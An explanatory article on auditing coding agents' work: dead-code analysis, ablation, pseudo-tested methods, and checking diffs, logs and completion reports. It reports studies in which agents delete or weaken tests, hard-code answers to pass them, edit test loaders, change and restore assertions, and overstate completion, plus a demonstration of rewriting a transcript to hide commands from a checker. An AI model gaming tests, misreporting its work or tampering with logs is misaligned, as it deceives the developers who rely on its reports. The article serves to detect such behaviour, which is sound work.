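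When *deadcode* reports a function as dead, it is usually right. The analysis accounts for every call Go code could make, including calls through interfaces and reflection, which lets a running program look up methods and call them. It can still be wrong if code in another language calls the function, or if a rare compiler instruction gives the function a second name. It may also miss some dead functions because it overestimates which functions a call could reach.

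The analysis needs a `main` function, so it can't start from a library alone. As Donovan explains, a developer can start from the library's tests instead, because Go generates a `main` function for them. For a deliverable audit, the demo would be a better starting point. If the analysis can't reach any of the library's sorting code from the demo, the demo doesn't use that code.

### Calls that are hard to see in the source

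This approach works less well in Python, where a program can choose what to call while it is running. The following program sorts two rows, moves the cursor and prints the result:

```python
HANDLERS = {}

def handles(event):
    def register(function):
        HANDLERS[event] = function
        return function
    return register

@handles("sort")
def sort_rows(table):
    table.rows.sort()

class Table:
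    def __init__(self, rows):
        self.rows = rows
        self.cursor = 0

    def move_down(self):
        self.cursor += 1

class CsvExporter:
    def export(self, table):
        return ",".join(table.rows)

class Toolbar:
    def __init__(self, exporter):
        self.exporter = exporter

    def click(self, event, table):
        HANDLERS[event](table)

    def press(self, key, table):
        getattr(table, "move_" + key)()

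    def save(self, table):
        return self.exporter.export(table)

table = Table(["pear", "apple"])
toolbar = Toolbar(CsvExporter())
toolbar.click("sort", table)
toolbar.press("down", table)
print(toolbar.save(table))
```

The name `sort_rows` appears only in its definition, so its reference count is zero, but the function still runs. The line above the definition, `@handles("sort")`, is a decorator, which passes the function to other code. That code stores the function under the name "sort" in a registry, a dictionary called `HANDLERS`, where `click` later finds it.

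Many web frameworks for Python use decorators in this way. *Vulture* has an option to ignore all functions with a given decorator, which avoids the false alarms. But the tool would then also ignore a handler for an event that never occurs.

`move_down` is harder to find because the program builds its name from "move_" and "down". Searching strings wouldn't help because none of them contains the full name.

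The source of `save` shows the call to `export` but not the exporter's class, because the program creates the exporter elsewhere and passes it in (dependency injection). If a call graph leaves out the uncertain edge, `CsvExporter.export` looks dead. If it adds an edge to every method called `export`, it may include exporters that the program never uses.

### Checking "unreachable" verdicts by running the program

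Programs may contain few such calls, or the calls may matter little. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) measured the effect of these calls in two Python programs: asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which looks for a website's subdomains. The paper focused on security, because a security tool may drop a scanner's warning about a flawed function before anyone sees it if a call graph suggests that the program can't reach that function.

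They built call graphs with Joern, a widely used code analysis tool, and listed the functions that had no path from an entry point. Their entry points included the top-level code of every file, which made it easier for functions to count as reachable. They then ran the programs with a coverage tool, which records the lines that execute. Any listed function that ran had been wrongly classified as unreachable. The method gives only a minimum number of errors, because other inputs might have reached some of the functions that didn't run.

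In asciinema, the call graph reached 11 of the 134 functions. Of the other 123, at least 113 (92%) ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions that the call graph did not reach ran (79%), even though the program had no network access and its code for processing successful searches never executed.

The asciinema figure includes runs that the researchers designed after seeing the verdicts, some of them to reach particular functions. The project's own unmodified integration script ran 86 of the 123 (70%). The researchers chose these two programs because Joern's results differed from call graphs that other researchers had built by hand, so the percentages are not estimates for Python programs in general.

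Larger studies also found many missing calls. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite *DyPyBench*, a 2024 study of 39 Python projects. In that study, the call graphs from another tool, PyCG, contained only 49% of the calls that occurred when the projects ran. Most of the missing calls were to Python's built-in types, and those calls would rarely matter in an audit of a library.

Many of the calls Joern missed in asciinema resemble those in the example above. The program stores a class for each command, such as play or record, and creates an object from the right class after reading the user's input. Other missed calls aren't written as calls, because Python can run a function when the code reads a property of an object or enters a `with` block, which programs often use to open and close files.

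Correcting all 113 errors took 50 added edges, but just four of those edges corrected 50 of the errors. Three of the four, for the play and record commands, made 27 more functions reachable. The fourth, to a recording function that the program passes as a default value, added another 23. Similarly, if an audit of an agent's library missed the one call that connects the demo to the library, everything reachable only through that call would appear unused.

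The study also shows that agreement between two static analyses can be misleading. In asciinema, 66 functions were unreachable according to both the hand-built call graph and Joern, but at least 57 of them ran. The people who built the graph may have chosen not to count property reads and `with` blocks as calls, which could explain some of the discrepancy.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried to make the verdicts safer by changing "not reachable" to "unknown" when the graph showed signs of being incomplete. One sign was a name starting with an underscore, a group that includes the special methods Python calls automatically. Another was a function with no known calls to or from it. The rule caught 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r.

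Most of that success came from the name check. Without it, the rule caught only 14 errors in asciinema and none in Sublist3r, and it missed all five security warnings that Joern had wrongly placed in unreachable code. The missing edge was often several calls away from the function, so nothing about the function or its file looked unusual. Too few of the "unreachable" verdicts went uncontradicted for the researchers to measure how often the rule would also weaken correct verdicts.

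The rule did not help with libraries. If every public function is an entry point, only functions whose names start with an underscore can be unreachable, and the name check changes all of those verdicts to "unknown".

The Microsoft audit was easier than a general search for dead code because it looked for four known subsystems in a demo that the tests had already identified, and most of the demo's links to the library were ordinary imports. A zero count is stronger evidence of unused code in that setting than in a Python program that looks up its functions in a registry. Where the code uses registries or dependency injection, an audit should report a zero count only as "no reference found" until someone has run the code to check whether it is used.

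After counting references, an auditor could measure coverage, which *Vulture*'s documentation describes as more reliable for finding unused code, provided that every branch runs. For the table library, this would mean recording which library functions execute during the 222 tests. If no selection method ran, the tested behaviour came from somewhere else. If one did run, only ablation could show whether the demo depended on it.

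## Confirming a verdict by switching the code off

Ma and colleagues checked 15 of their 48 verdicts by ablation, disabling one piece of the library at a time and rerunning the tests.

### How to disable one subsystem

1. Run the subsystem's tests on the delivered demo and record which ones pass.
2. Find the library method that changes the subsystem's state, such as the one that stores a new column width.
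3. Replace the body of that method with code that does nothing (a no-op), but keep its name, parameters and return type.
4. Rebuild the project and confirm that it compiles.
5. Run the same tests again and compare the results.

The auditor has to keep the signature because other code may refer to the method. If the auditor deleted the whole method, the project might not compile, and every test would fail whether or not the behaviour depended on the method. A failed build can also make a working library look unused, because the browser may keep showing the old version of the demo, which leaves the score unchanged.

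In Claude's first run with the looser prompt (c9-R1), the library's `setColumnWidth` method works out a column's new width, applies the minimum and stores the result. In simplified form, the ablation looks like this:

```typescript
// Before
setColumnWidth(column: string, width: number): void {
  this.widths[column] = Math.max(this.minWidth, width);
}

// After
setColumnWidth(column: string, width: number): void {
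  return;
}
```

The demo originally passed all 29 resizing tests. With the method disabled, it passed 17. The other 12 failed because the demo relies on the library to store column widths, and the widths had stopped changing. The 17 that still passed presumably check things that don't require the width to change, such as whether the resize handle appears.

GPT's first run with the same prompt also passed all 222 tests, and its library also has a service for resizing columns, but the demo never imports that service. The demo has its own `resizeColumn` function, which adds the distance dragged to the current width and applies the minimum width. When Ma and colleagues disabled the library's version, the demo still passed 29 of 29 tests.

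### All fifteen results

Ma and colleagues switched off every subsystem with the verdict "unused", and three with the verdict "in use" as controls. In the run names, c3 stands for the cautionary prompt and c9 for the looser one.

| Subsystem | Verdict | Runs | Tests passed before | Tests passed after |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Selection | Unused | Claude c9-R2, c9-R3; GPT c3-R1, c3-R2, c9-R1 | 62 of 62 | 62 of 62 |
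| Sorting | Unused | Claude c9-R3; GPT c3-R1, c3-R2, c9-R1 | 28 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Column resizing | Unused | GPT c3-R1, c3-R2, c9-R1 | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Column resizing | In use | Claude c9-R1 | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Grid navigation | In use | Claude c3-R1 | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| Grid navigation | In use | GPT c3-R2 | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |

None of the 12 unused subsystems affected the score when disabled, but all three controls did. The 12 unchanged scores are not surprising, since the demo never imports those services. However, the ablations make it unlikely that the tested behaviour reached one of them indirectly, through a larger library component.

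Ablation is more informative when the reference count is positive, but Ma and colleagues ablated only three of the 28 subsystems with the verdict "in use". The other 25 verdicts rest on the reference count alone. Checking them would take little computing time, since one agent's run of the full test suite took 52 seconds.

This check cannot confirm the eight "missing" verdicts, because there is no working library code to disable. An auditor could still disable the demo's own version of the feature and check that the tests fail, which would confirm where the behaviour comes from.

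The size of a drop is hard to interpret. With grid navigation disabled, Claude's demo passed 15 fewer of the 34 tests and GPT's demo passed seven fewer. This doesn't show that GPT's demo depends less on its library, because Claude may have put more of its navigation code in the method that the researchers disabled.

### Methods that nobody would miss

Mutation testing, a technique from the 1970s, uses the same experiment to check a program's tests. Testers put a deliberate fault into the program and run the tests. If every test still passes, the test suite has a gap. An ablation is a mutation with one very large fault, but auditors and mutation testers interpret an unchanged score using different assumptions, either of which can be wrong. A mutation tester assumes that the code matters and blames the tests, while an auditor assumes that the tests are adequate and concludes that nothing uses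 the code.

Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, removed the whole logic of one method at a time. They call a method pseudo-tested if the tests run it but none of them fails when its logic is gone. This is their example, translated from Java into Python:

```python
class Calculation:
    def __init__(self):
        self.value = 0

    def add(self, x):
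        self.value += x

    def is_even(self):
        return self.value % 2 == 0

def test_calculation():
    calc = Calculation()
    calc.add(6)
    assert calc.is_even()
```

The test runs every line of the class. If `add` does nothing, the value stays at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes. An auditor who relied on this test would conclude that `add` was unused, although the test calls it and any program that adds an odd number needs it.

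For a method that returns a number, a string or a true-or-false value, Niedermayr and colleagues tried two constants, such as 0 and 1. They counted the method as tested if either constant made a test fail. One constant isn't enough because it may be the value the test expects. Here, the test would pass if `is_even` always returned true and fail if it always returned false. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021), an industrial case study, calls such methods partially tested. An audit should try both values too, for example on a method that returns whether a row is selected.

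Niedermayr and colleagues studied 14 Java projects. In the six with unit tests, an average of 11% of the methods they checked were pseudo-tested. In the eight with system tests, which run a whole program and check the end result, the average was 35%, with one project at 71%. The Microsoft study's browser tests are closer to system tests, since they operate a complete application. But the 35% average can't be used to estimate how often that study's ablations mislead, because it includes methods for logging and caching, which have little visible effect, whereas Ma and colleagues disabled the methods that make each feature work.

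Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the experiment on 21 Java projects and found pseudo-tested methods in every one. These made up 2,540 of the 28,808 methods (9%), ranging from 1% to 46% by project. One writes the same data to two output streams. Its test checked only that the streams matched, which they also did when both were empty. Another contained an optimisation that 68 tests ran, but those tests gave the same results without it.

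The lead developers of three projects reviewed 101 of these methods and considered only 30 worth more testing. The others included debugging aids, generated code and methods too simple to need a test. An audit will therefore produce more useful results if it switches off the items the user requested rather than every method in the library.

Removing a method's whole body also needs far fewer test runs than ordinary mutation testing. In an example from *Descartes* (2018), which describes a tool for finding pseudo-tested methods, two versions of a method were enough to expose the problem, while a conventional tool created 45. Smaller faults can also hide the problem. In one project that Vera-Pérez and colleagues examined, the tests detected all 69 small faults in a method because each fault made the program crash, but every test passed when the method did nothing. An ablated method should therefore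 do nothing rather than raise an error, because a crash can make a test fail even if the test doesn't depend on what the method does.

### Three explanations for an unchanged score

If the tests still pass after an ablation, there are three possible explanations:

- The demo doesn't use the code.
- The demo uses the code, but the tests don't check its effects.
- Another piece of code produces the same behaviour when the original is disabled.

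*Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2019) lists four conditions for a test to detect a removed method body: the test must run the method, the removal must change the program's state, the change must reach a point the test can observe, and the test must check it there. The paper analyses 312 undetected removals in 15 Java projects, all in methods that the tests ran. In 63% of cases, the removal changed the program's state, but the change never reached the test or the test didn't check it. In the rest, the test inputs were too narrow for the removal to change the state. For example, a test that only compares two equal sets can't detect that the comparison now always returns true.

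Tests that an agent wrote for its own work may use mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, such as a fake payment service that always accepts the card. If a test uses a mock of the sort service, disabling the real service does not change the test's result. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1.2 million code changes in which coding agents added mocks more often than human developers did. In the paper's own benchmark of 165 tasks, the mocks and checks that coding agents wrote were more likely to run than those from language models working without an agent's tools, particularly in Java, but were no better at detecting faults in how the code used its dependencies. It is safer to run an ablation on tests that exercise the real components.

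*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), a study of pull requests, found that agents often ignore existing code and write different code that does the same job. A developer may then fix a bug in the original and miss the copy. The copy also complicates ablation if the program switches to it when the original returns nothing.

The auditor can distinguish the three explanations with coverage data and a positive control. The auditor first runs the unmodified demo with a coverage tool to see whether the tests execute the method, then runs a positive control, which is an experiment in which the tests should fail. For column resizing, the auditor could force every column to keep its width, no matter which code tries to change it.

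| Explanation | Does the method run during the tests? | Do tests fail when the behaviour stops altogether? |
|---|---|---|
| The demo doesn't use the code | No | Yes, if the tests check the behaviour |
| The tests don't check its effects | Yes | No |
| Another copy produces the behaviour | Yes | Yes |

Comparing coverage before and after the ablation can also help find a fallback copy, if the program has one, because some of the copy's lines may run only when the original is disabled. But a method that never runs during the tests may still run in a part of the demo that the tests don't cover.

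In the Microsoft study, Claude's resizing ablation works as a positive control for GPT's. The same 29 tests ran on both demos, and 12 failed when Claude's columns stopped changing width. Since the tests do check resizing, GPT's unchanged score means that its column widths came from somewhere other than the method the researchers disabled.

Selection and sorting, which account for nine of the 12 "unused" verdicts, have no equivalent control. The risk of error is small because the demos don't import those services, and some of the tests directly check the order of the rows after a click. Even so, Ma and colleagues could easily have run this control. In all three of Claude's runs with the cautionary prompt, the selection and sorting code has the verdict "in use", and disabling it in one of them would have shown how many tests fail.

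### Code that runs but has no effect

The hardest case for a reference count is code that the program calls on every run but that has no effect on the result. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found several examples in an open-source agent system whose documentation claims 25 mechanisms from cognitive science, such as "causal reasoning" and "theory of mind". They asked what each module computes and whether that value reaches the system's output.

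The results of 18 of the 25 modules never reach the output. Four modules' results do, but only as decorative text or unused metadata. The remaining three are partial cases. One computes seven intermediate results, then sends a language model a request that uses none of them. None of the 25 modules influences what the system does next.

One module is supposed to coordinate two "hemispheres", but its broadcast method contains only `pass`, and its balance value was 0.5 under five different settings. A check for empty bodies would find the broadcast method but miss the balance calculation, which contains real statements. Another module is supposed to compute a "consciousness score" from the other modules' contents, but it returned 0.3867 for all 200 different sets of contents it was given. A reference count would show that such code is in use, and a coverage tool would show that it runs.

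To expose this kind of code, Chen and colleagues changed a module's inputs or internal values and compared the results. In one controller, changing two of the internal calculations did not change a single bit of the output. This comparison is stricter than rerunning a test suite because it covers the entire output, including parts no test checks. It works only if the program otherwise gives the same output each time, so an auditor may have to make it use the same random numbers in every run.

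Chen and colleagues also repaired two modules, which served as positive controls. As delivered, a planning module solved only one of 36 test tasks. It solved 23 after four repairs and all 36 after a fifth. In the controller, connecting one of the discarded calculations cut the error by 52%, although this was a single training run on a task that suited the mechanism. These improvements show that the measurements could detect a module's contribution once it was properly connected.

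In the first stage of this study, four language-model agents traced the code and gave the verdicts, so that stage was not a deterministic audit. The researchers archived the line numbers behind each verdict so that others can check them, but they didn't measure whether a second set of agents would agree. Their experiments on 11 of the modules contradicted none of the verdicts, but the other 14 verdicts depend on reading the code. The results come from one unusual project, so they don't indicate how common inert code is in coding agents' work.

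### Removing the whole deliverable

An auditor can also remove everything the agent wrote and see how many tests still pass. *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into a benchmark of 522 tasks. In each task, an AI system rebuilds a Python package from a description of its public interface, and the package's own tests score the result.

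The tests need two reference runs. A run on the original source code gives the ceiling *c*, the number of tests that a perfect reconstruction should pass. A run on an empty package gives the floor *f*. If the rebuilt package passes *p* tests, its score is:

(p − f) / (c − f)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The floor matters for pandera, a package for checking data, because 1,577 of its 1,807 tests pass even with all its code removed. A reconstruction that passed 1,692 tests would have a pass rate of 94% but a score of only 0.5, because it would have gained 115 of the 230 tests that depend on the missing code.

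The floor was zero for all but 87 of the 522 tasks. In 52 of these 87, the passing tests checked version numbers, package metadata or data files. In 21, the test suite counted skipped or empty tests as passes. In the other 14, the tests exercised supporting code in the repository rather than the package itself. Jin and colleagues excluded any project with a gap of fewer than five tests between floor and ceiling, since one test either way would have changed the score too much.

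The ceiling has to be measured in the same set-up as the agent's score. The normal installation of markupsafe, a package for handling web text safely, passes 79 tests, but 41 of them need a compiled component that isn't written in Python, and the agents only had to rebuild the Python code. Jin and colleagues therefore ran the original Python files through the same process as the reconstructions, so that no agent lost points for lacking the compiled component.

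A high score could still be false if the tests ran someone else's code. Python may already have the real package installed, and a test that imports it by name can get that copy instead of the agent's. Before Jin and colleagues added a check for this, 22 repositories appeared to pass every test, and one result was 212% of its ceiling. Their check records where each of the package's modules came from during the scored run. The verdict is "not exercised" if the tests imported none of them, and "leaked" if any came from outside the agent's files. Either verdict sets the score to zero.

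This check shows that the tests loaded the agent's code, but not that they depended on it. A score above the floor adds evidence that the package as a whole made a difference. Neither result can show that a particular function is in use, because a package can score well even if some of its functions are dead. To test a particular function, the auditor has to switch off that function itself.

Jin and colleagues could measure each floor before any agent started, because the tests were the same for everyone and used the package directly. In the Microsoft study, the agents also wrote the demo that the tests ran on, so each run would need its own floor. GPT's second run with the looser prompt (c9-R2) has no library, only a single-file demo of 1,758 lines, which passed 221 tests. Its floor is also 221 because there is no library to remove, so its score is 0. The other ten delivered demos all use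 their library's grid navigation and might not compile without it, so an auditor would have to measure their floors by disabling the library's methods rather than deleting its files.

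## Checking the change and the completion report against the record

Ablation is only as reliable as the tests it reruns, and in most projects those tests are in the same repository as the code. An agent that can't make a test pass can delete it, skip it or change its expected result. An auditor can detect much of this by rerunning the tests and examining the diff.

The completion report needs checking too. An auditor can compare it with the record of the agent's work, which includes the diff, the project's version history and, if the harness kept one, a log of the agent's commands.

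### Test tampering

*dunnit* reruns the test command itself, but the exit code reflects only the tests that ran, so the command succeeds if the agent deleted the only failing test.

The tool therefore also searches the diff for signs of tampering. Several of its rules concern assertions, the lines in a test that compare a result with the expected one. Every rule can also flag a legitimate edit:

| Rule | What it detects | A legitimate edit that sets it off |
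|---|---|---|
| Deleted tests | A test file that the agent deleted or moved out of the tests | The user asked the agent to remove a feature, and its tests went with it |
| Added skips | A marker such as `@pytest.mark.skip` | The user asked the agent to skip a test that fails at random until someone repairs it |
| Focused tests | A marker such as `.only` or `fit`, which makes the test runner ignore all other tests | A TypeScript test calls a curve-fitting function named `fit` |
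| Removed assertions | Test files that lose more assertions than they gain | One assertion about a whole table replaces ten about single cells |
| Trivial assertions | A line such as `assert True` | A test that only checks that the program starts ends with this line |
| Test configuration | A setting such as `--ignore`, which makes the runner pass over some files | The agent excludes a folder of third-party code that has its own tests |
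| Protected files | Any change to a file on the protected list | The user asked for a change to an automated workflow on the list |

*dunnit* avoids some false alarms by applying each pattern only to the relevant file types, so it doesn't flag a call to `fit` in a Python file. It also ignores markers inside strings. For other false alarms, a person can review the edit and run the tool with `--allow` and the name of the rule, which turns the failure into a warning. This option exists only on the command line, so the agent can't add an exception to the settings file. The fixed command in the project's automation doesn't include an exception either.

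The rule on removed assertions compares totals, so it misses an assertion that the agent weakened. Suppose a test contains `assert mul(2, 3) == 6`, and the agent changes the 6 to a 5 to match a faulty function. The diff removes one assertion and adds one, so the net loss is zero. To catch this, an auditor can restore the original test files and run them on the new code. This check also raises false alarms, because the old tests will rightly fail if the user asked for a change in behaviour.

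*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower rule in its study of agents that meet obstacles they can't remove, such as a source folder they have no permission to change. A removal counts only if a test that existed before the run loses all its original assertions. Tests the agent wrote itself don't count, since rewriting one's own draft is ordinary work. A diff against the version from before the run has much the same effect, because the agent's discarded drafts never appear in it.

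In 17,736 runs with such obstacles, their rules detected one removal and no new skips. They found ten runs in which the agent tried to edit a file that loads the tests, so that the tests would run a substitute function instead of the project's own. This needs no change to the tests, so a rule that checks only assertions and skip markers would miss it. The agents had instructions not to weaken existing tests, which may partly explain the low counts.

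### Code written to fit the tests

An agent can also leave the test files alone and write code that recognises their inputs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents programming problems in which agents can easily do this or edit the tests. It compares three ways of detecting this behaviour with human review and with each other: a check for edits to the test files, hidden tests and a language model acting as judge. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

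A check for edited test files can't detect hard-coded answers, because hard-coding doesn't change those files. The weak result for hidden tests is more surprising, but it may not hold for larger deliverables. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes EvilGenie's problems as single-step programming tasks. A judge can read a short solution in full more easily than a library of several thousand lines.

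*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured how many such cases fixed rules can find. Each coding problem had one altered assertion, so no correct solution could pass and every pass was a cheat. Three Claude models cheated 55 times in all, each time by adding a special case to the solution. The fixed rules found 27 of the 55 cheats (49%), and a model judge found all 55. The rules and the judge each flagged five of 202 honest runs.

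One rule searched the solution for values copied from the tests. It missed special cases that contained no distinctive value, such as a branch for inputs that are all zero. A stricter rule against such branches would also flag a lot of correct code, because many functions need to treat an empty or zero input separately.

Ghosh also found three runs in which the agent changed the impossible assertion, ran the tests and then restored the file. The diff shows none of this because the file ended up unchanged. A log of every command does, provided the agent can't edit the log. In a scripted demonstration, Ghosh used a program to rewrite the transcript stored on its own machine, hiding two commands from a checker that read that copy. A second log that the agent couldn't access still contained them. When Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same opportunity in 40 runs, it never touched the transcript,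 so the demonstration shows a weakness in the set-up rather than a common behaviour.

### How often reports are wrong, and about what

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one, which gave 467. They dropped 16 that were outside the study's scope and 16 whose status they couldn't settle, leaving 435. Some of these reports describe work partway through a conversation, so not all of them are completion reports.

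One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another checked the results. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not fully support it. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

The figure applies to developers who agreed to log their sessions and worked in public repositories. It may also be too low for that group, because Yang and colleagues could not tell whether claims were true when the evidence was missing, but kept reports with such claims in the total.

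To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, they classified 339 claims from a different set of cases, in which a user had challenged the agent's claim and the agent had admitted the problem. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated success, 45 (13.3%) misreported observations, 42 (12.4%) gave faulty technical explanations and 28 (8.3%) attributed evidence to the wrong thing. Some claims belong to more than one category. Users noticed all of these errors, so the shares may differ from those in the random sample.

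Yang and colleagues divide the four categories into 11 subtypes. They did not test which of these a program could settle, but their definitions and cases give a fair idea:

| What the agent got wrong | Claims | Could a program settle it? |
|---|---:|---|
| A number | 11 | Usually, by counting again |
| Whether or when it did something | 13 | Usually, from a complete log or the diff |
| The result of a check | 21 | Usually, by running the check again |
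| Which version contains the work | 12 | Usually, by comparing commits |
| Where information came from | 3 | Sometimes, by searching for the text |
| Which part of the project it changed | 13 | Sometimes, if the request names the part |
| Whether the work is complete | 110 | Only if someone has listed the required parts |
| Whether the code handles a certain condition | 71 | Rarely, because it needs a test of that condition |
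| Whether an intermediate result proves the final one | 56 | Rarely, though a program can check which tests ran |
| What caused a problem | 25 | Rarely |
| How a tool behaves in general | 17 | Sometimes, because one counterexample can disprove a rule |

The four subtypes that a program could usually settle cover at most 57 of the 339 claims, or 17%. Checking the largest subtype, with 110 claims, depends on a checklist. In one case, the user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent updated a form component, the project built, and the agent reported that all changes were in place. But the page had its own controls for adding and editing entries, which still used plain text fields. A checklist that named these controls would have shown that they were unchanged, whereas a rule that looked for a changed component and a successful build would have passed the work.

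Claims about conditions, such as whether a new setting takes effect, are harder to check. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. A program could confirm the edit, but the interface still requested 100 results, so the new default never applied. To discover this, an auditor would have to trace the call from the interface or run a search that should return more than 100 results.

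The same is true of intermediate results. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the application it belonged to, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally in the real application, but it promptly hung there. A log would confirm the 19-millisecond result, but it would not show that a test with a stand-in was the wrong way to support a claim about the real application.

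### Counts, destinations and commits

Three cases from the study show what a program can check. In the simplest, an agent created 4 to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. The folder contained the original 6 files and the 4 new ones, so the correct number was 10. A program can count the files before and after the agent's work and compare the counts with the report. It must count the same thing as the agent, because if finished items stay in the folder, there will be more files than pending items.

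The mistake did not harm the files, but the project's status file also contained the wrong total. Agents that resume a long task often rely on such files, so an error there can last longer than one in a chat message.

In the second case, a pull request came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository. The agent merged the necessary changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". However, it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the fork. The tests could not reveal this mistake because the code itself was correct. The user noticed it because the pull request still showed conflicts. A program could have fetched the pull request's latest commit from the hosting service and compared it with the agent's commit.

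In the third case, an agent pushed a fix to a branch and reported that the fix was already in a certain pull request. That pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. Git, the standard version-control system, has a command for this question:

```
git merge-base --is-ancestor FIX MERGED
```

`FIX` stands for the identifier of the fix, and `MERGED` for that of the merged version. The command returns exit code 0 if the merged version's history contains the fix and 1 if it does not. Here it would have returned 1. It can also return 1 for a correct report, because some teams combine all the commits in a pull request into a single new one when they merge. The fix is then in the code, but its original commit is not in the history, so the auditor has to compare the contents instead.

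A similar comparison would have helped an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy". The health check had succeeded, but its output showed an older commit because the server was still running the old version.

These comparisons need information from outside the project folder, such as the state of a pull request or a server. *dunnit* makes no network requests itself, so a developer would have to add a command that fetches this information. That could be worth the effort, because once a user in the study had challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time.

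### Did the tests run on the delivered version?

An auditor can check the claim "the tests pass" by running the tests again on the delivered files. If the agent reports "I ran the tests and they passed," the auditor needs a log to check it, because the claim is about the past. The log matters most when the auditor can't rerun the tests, perhaps because they take days or need access to a paid service.

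Suppose an agent working on the sort service leaves this log, in which the last column gives a shortened checksum of the file after each step:

| Step | Event | `sort.ts` |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | The agent edits `sort.ts` | a41c |
| 2 | The agent runs the tests, and all 28 pass | a41c |
| 3 | The agent edits `sort.ts` again | 9be2 |
| 4 | The agent reports that all 28 tests pass | 9be2 |

An ordering check looks for edits made after the last successful test run. The work fails this check because the edit at step 3 came after the tests at step 2. An identity check compares the delivered file's checksum with the file's checksum at each successful run. The work also fails this check, because no successful run used the delivered version, 9be2.

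The two checks give different results if the agent undoes its second edit before finishing. The ordering check still fails because undoing a change is also an edit, but the identity check passes because the delivered file is again the version the agent tested. The identity check also catches changes that the log doesn't list as edits, such as those a formatting script makes. It should cover every file that can affect the tests and no others, or it would fail when the agent corrects a spelling mistake in the README after testing.

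*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of mismatch. The benchmark has coding agents build or improve other AI agents, then freezes the delivered files and tests them on new cases. The researchers compared each coding agent's final report with its actions, the frozen files and the feedback it had received. They counted a report as unsupported only if this record contradicted it.

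| | Building an agent | Improving an agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that asserted completion | 23 | 17 |
| Reports that the record contradicted | 6 | 3 |

All nine contradicted reports were claims of completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure was contradicted, so an auditor with limited time should start with claims of completion. AI systems proposed the labels and the researchers reviewed them.

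In four of the six contradicted reports on building an agent, the agent said its code worked but had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. The delivered program may still have worked, but the report misstated the evidence for it, and comparing checksums would have been enough to show this.

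GPT-5.5 made a different mistake. It wrote several versions, and the benchmark kept the third because it scored highest on the practice cases. The agent's final report described improvements to one file, but the agent had made them only in the fourth version. In the delivered version, that file was byte-for-byte identical to the one the agent started with. A program could detect this by checking whether the diff includes every file that the report describes as changed.

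Finding other contradictions requires comparing numbers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its record contained scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. A program could easily find that error if the report gave the scores in a fixed format. If the report were in ordinary prose, the program would first have to work out which tasks and rounds the sentence referred to.

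The agents in *Knowing When to Stop* end a task by filling in a short form with a field called `verified`, which makes the claim easy to read but not as easy to check. Chen and colleagues accept a positive answer only if a relevant test or command succeeded on the delivered version of the code, inside the real project. A successful run on an earlier version or a separate copy does not count.

The agents gave 5,674 positive answers across the runs that this audit covered. The researchers have settled only 54 of them, with 37 supported and 17 contradicted. The share of contradicted answers could be anything from 0.3% to 99.35%, depending on the other 5,620. An audit therefore needs a third verdict, "unresolved", and should never count a claim as true or false just because nobody has examined it.

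Even a simple check, such as whether a test run succeeded, can go wrong. In Ghosh's 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent had to write its report to a file. In five of those runs, its first command wrote both the code and a report that the tests had passed, before any test had run. The tests then failed, and the agent corrected all five reports before it finished.

Ghosh's program at first misjudged four of the five, partly because of how it read exit codes. When an agent ran the tests and then displayed a file in the same command, the shell returned only the exit code for displaying the file. That step succeeded, so the program recorded a successful test run. Recording the test command's exit code separately avoids this. An auditor should also apply the ordering check to the final report rather than to earlier drafts, or it would flag claims that these five agents had already withdrawn.

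### Did the agent read the files?

Agents also report on what they have read, particularly after a code review. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested these reports in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* using five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files for each task fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, so the agents had no technical reason to skip any.

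Their coverage check uses no language model. For each file, it lists the lines that appear in no other file of the task. The file counts as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a command the agent ran. Requiring a unique line means that a list of file names doesn't count as reading the files, and a line that several files share, such as a copyright notice, doesn't count as evidence for any of them.

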